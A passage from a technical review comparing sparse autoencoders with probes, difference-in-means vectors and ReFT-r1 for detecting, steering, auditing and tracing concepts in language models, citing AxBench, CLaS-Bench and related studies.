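| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
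| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model best. The probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. Choosing the SAE's latent with labels greatly improved detection but didn't improve steering.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, does reasonably well at both detection and steering because it is trained for both. It learns a single direction w and computes ReLU(w · x) on each token's activation x, as a latent would. It then averages the k largest of these values, multiplies w by that average, and adds the product to every activation. Training adjusts w until the network, with this edit in place, assigns high probability to example answers that contain the concept. A penalty on the remaining values keeps the detector's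 output near zero on most tokens.

G-SAE's label loss trains only the encoder, so its decoder direction gets no feedback from the network's output. Guide Labs used such feedback in Steerling's later training phases. A supervised SAE latent could also be trained with it, but the AxBench results suggest that most of the benefit would come from the training objective rather than from the dictionary, since ReFT-r1 achieves its score without one.

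The SAEs had some disadvantages in this test. Those for the 2B model were trained on the base version, but the test used the instruction-tuned version. The automatic descriptions also tend to be about individual words, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with a strong effect on the output, the SAE's scores on the 9B model came close to ReFT-r1's, but this also dropped the concepts that had no such latent.

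A more recent comparison also favours working directly with activations. CLaS-Bench tests how well a method makes Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. A difference in means scored 84.5 when computed on the residual stream and 42.3 when computed on SAE latents. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

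G-SAE beat a difference-in-means vector on two of its four steering goals, but it was trained on far more labelled text. A fair test would use the same examples for both methods and also compare them with ReFT-r1.

### Removing a concept without labels that isolate it

Marks sees more promise for SAEs when people know which concept they want to remove but have no data that separates it from the one they want to keep. In the test with professors and nurses described earlier, gender and profession always go together in the training biographies. A probe trained on those biographies to detect gender could just as well be detecting profession. With an SAE, a person can read the descriptions of the latents and remove those that seem to concern gender.

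Marks concedes that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, so this example is easier than he had thought. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise often, since anyone willing to put that much effort into interpretability could collect better data instead.

Supervised latents don't have this advantage in its original form, because training them requires the missing labels. They could still help if the labels came from other text. For example, someone could train a gender latent on general text, where gender and profession are less correlated, and apply it to the biographies. But a gender probe trained on the same text could be used in the same way.

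### What a joint dictionary could add

The best argument for a dictionary is that its entries explain an activation together, whereas each separately trained direction is compared with the activation on its own. Suppose swearing adds (1, 0) to the activation and toxicity adds (0.6, 0.8). A friendly text with swearing has the activation (1, 0). Its dot product with the toxicity direction is 0.6, which wrongly suggests moderate toxicity. A dictionary with both directions can represent the activation correctly, as one unit of swearing and no toxicity.

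A probe can also learn not to confuse swearing with toxicity if its training data include friendly swearing labeled as non-toxic. It would then learn a direction such as (0, 1), which gives 0 for swearing and 0.8 for toxicity. The dictionary therefore has its clearest advantage when the toxicity labels don't cover the confusing cases but another dictionary entry does.

When the toxicity latent is active, a person can also see which other latents are active on the same token and how much of the activation the dictionary leaves unexplained, whereas a probe gives only one number. We can compute the cosine between any two separately trained directions, so measuring overlap between listed concepts doesn't require a joint dictionary. But those cosines won't reveal overlap with something nobody trained a probe for.

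Researchers have partly measured this benefit for ordinary SAEs by using latents to find faults in datasets. In an early version of their experiment, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected the data for the final comparison, so the SAE probably contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score.

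Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, a latent for punctuation scored 0.82 because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent for bad grammar often disagreed with labels that turned out to be wrong. They then used ordinary logistic regression to find both problems. For the first, they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looked at where it gave its highest scores. The SAE's main practical advantage was that descriptions of its latents already existed. But on the mislabelled sentences, the grammar latent was right more often than logistic regression.

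This evidence concerns latents learned without labels. Researchers could test what inducing features adds by comparing a guided SAE with an ordinary SAE plus a separate probe, using the same labels for both. The published experiments on G-SAE, AlignSAE and CB-SAE don't include that comparison. An ordinary SAE with a probe keeps the context that the dictionary provides, and nobody has shown that it loses anything compared with a guided SAE.

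### Keeping the same vocabulary

Ordinary SAEs trained from different random starts may share less than half of their latents, so any work that refers to particular latents has to be redone after retraining. With supervised latents, latent 17 can be the toxicity latent after every retraining. This helps software that reads the latent and people who keep records over months. The free latents can still change completely.

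Two latents with the same label can also behave differently. If the old and new toxicity latents are each right on 95% of texts, they may disagree on as many as 10%. Someone comparing toxicity before and after an update could then mistake a change in the detector for a change in the network. Testing both latents on a fixed set of texts would catch this, and a retrained probe would need the same test.

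Making different networks share a vocabulary may also make individual latents worse at predicting concepts. *SPARC* (2025) trains SAEs whose latents should mean the same thing across several models, and tests single latents on 432 labelled concepts in photographs. The latents tended to predict the labels better without the part of the loss that ties the models together. With the full loss, they still did better than latents from an earlier method for sharing them across models.

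### Auditing against a checklist

An auditor could list the concepts that matter, such as deception, medical advice or a user's ethnicity, and check which latents are active while a network makes decisions. Yang and colleagues propose something like this for AlignSAE, suggesting that an active latent shows which relation the model is using. They caution that the one-to-one match between latents and relations comes from their training. An active latent is evidence that information is present, but as the removal experiments in the previous section showed, whether the network uses that information has to be tested separately.

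Long checklists also produce many false alarms. If 1,000 latents are each wrongly active on one harmless text in 1,000, a harmless text will set off one false alarm on average. A set of 1,000 probes would have the same problem.

The more serious risk is that people will take a clean result as reassurance about things nobody listed. Few people would have put question marks on a checklist for harmful requests, or full stops on one for machine-written text. A companion study of the protein network found a latent for a motif that was missing from the standard database of protein annotations, so a dictionary built from that database would have had no entry for it. The motif surrounds a histidine in kinases, a family of enzymes. Free latents reduce this risk, but only if someone keeps examining them after the chosen latents show no problems.

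### Tracing a computation

The last use is to explain step by step how a network reaches an answer, in terms of chosen concepts. The written dictionary for indirect object identification is the best evidence that this can work, but it relied on an earlier study that had worked out most of the steps, and it covers only one kind of sentence.

Some of the best-known results would have been hard to get with features chosen in advance. Lindsey and colleagues asked a language model to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, latents for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit" were already active, and the line ended with "rabbit". Experiments that edited these latents supported the conclusion that the model had planned its rhyme. The same team studied how a model adds 36 and 59, and found one latent for a final digit of 5 and another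 for adding a number near 40 to one near 50. Someone listing arithmetic concepts in advance might well have included the first, but probably not the second.

### Known concepts and unknown ones

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) generalizes from this pattern. It argues that SAEs have done badly when researchers supplied the concept, as in detection and steering, and well when researchers wanted to discover it.

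Movva and colleagues' method for generating hypotheses is an example of the second kind of task. To learn which headlines attract readers, they train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, select the latents that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe each one. Each description, such as "mentions protests", is a hypothesis about what attracts clicks, which they can test by labelling headlines directly, without the latent. So a latent that misses half the protest headlines can still lead to a correct discovery, though it would make a poor monitor.

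Peng and colleagues don't claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts, and they cite some positive results. They also recognise that someone who thinks all the important problems involve known concepts could accept their distinction and still see little reason to work on SAEs.

Simpler tools can also work well for discovery. Marks reports that in an exercise where teams had to uncover a model's hidden objective, searching the training data by meaning worked well without any SAE. He also attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unexpected problems, and most of the rest to overseeing how a network thinks when no data isolate what needs overseeing.

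AxBench already combines the two approaches. Wu and colleagues took its concepts from descriptions of SAE latents, then trained supervised directions for them. Besides the 500 concepts in the main test, they released data for all 16,000 concepts in a Gemma Scope list, along with complete sets of DiffMean and ReFT-r1 directions. Each example costs less than $0.00006 to generate, so 144 examples for each of 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140, excluding the compute needed to train the directions. Adding a concept doesn't require retraining the existing directions. The result is a dictionary with chosen entries at the scale of an SAE, though nothing in its training makes the entries add up to the activation.

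In an October 2026 survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues give similar practical advice. For a known concept, they recommend starting with a well-tuned probe and giving every method the same number of labels. For control, they recommend trying directions taken straight from the activations before using a dictionary. They consider an SAE more worthwhile for discovery, for building a detailed vocabulary that people will reuse across many questions, or when tests show that it is more specific or efficient.

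A chosen dictionary could meet the first of these conditions. A hospital that monitors hundreds of overlapping medical concepts, for instance, might benefit from latents that account for one another, which separate probes don't do. To show this, researchers would have to train both on the same labels and compare their errors on texts where the concepts overlap.
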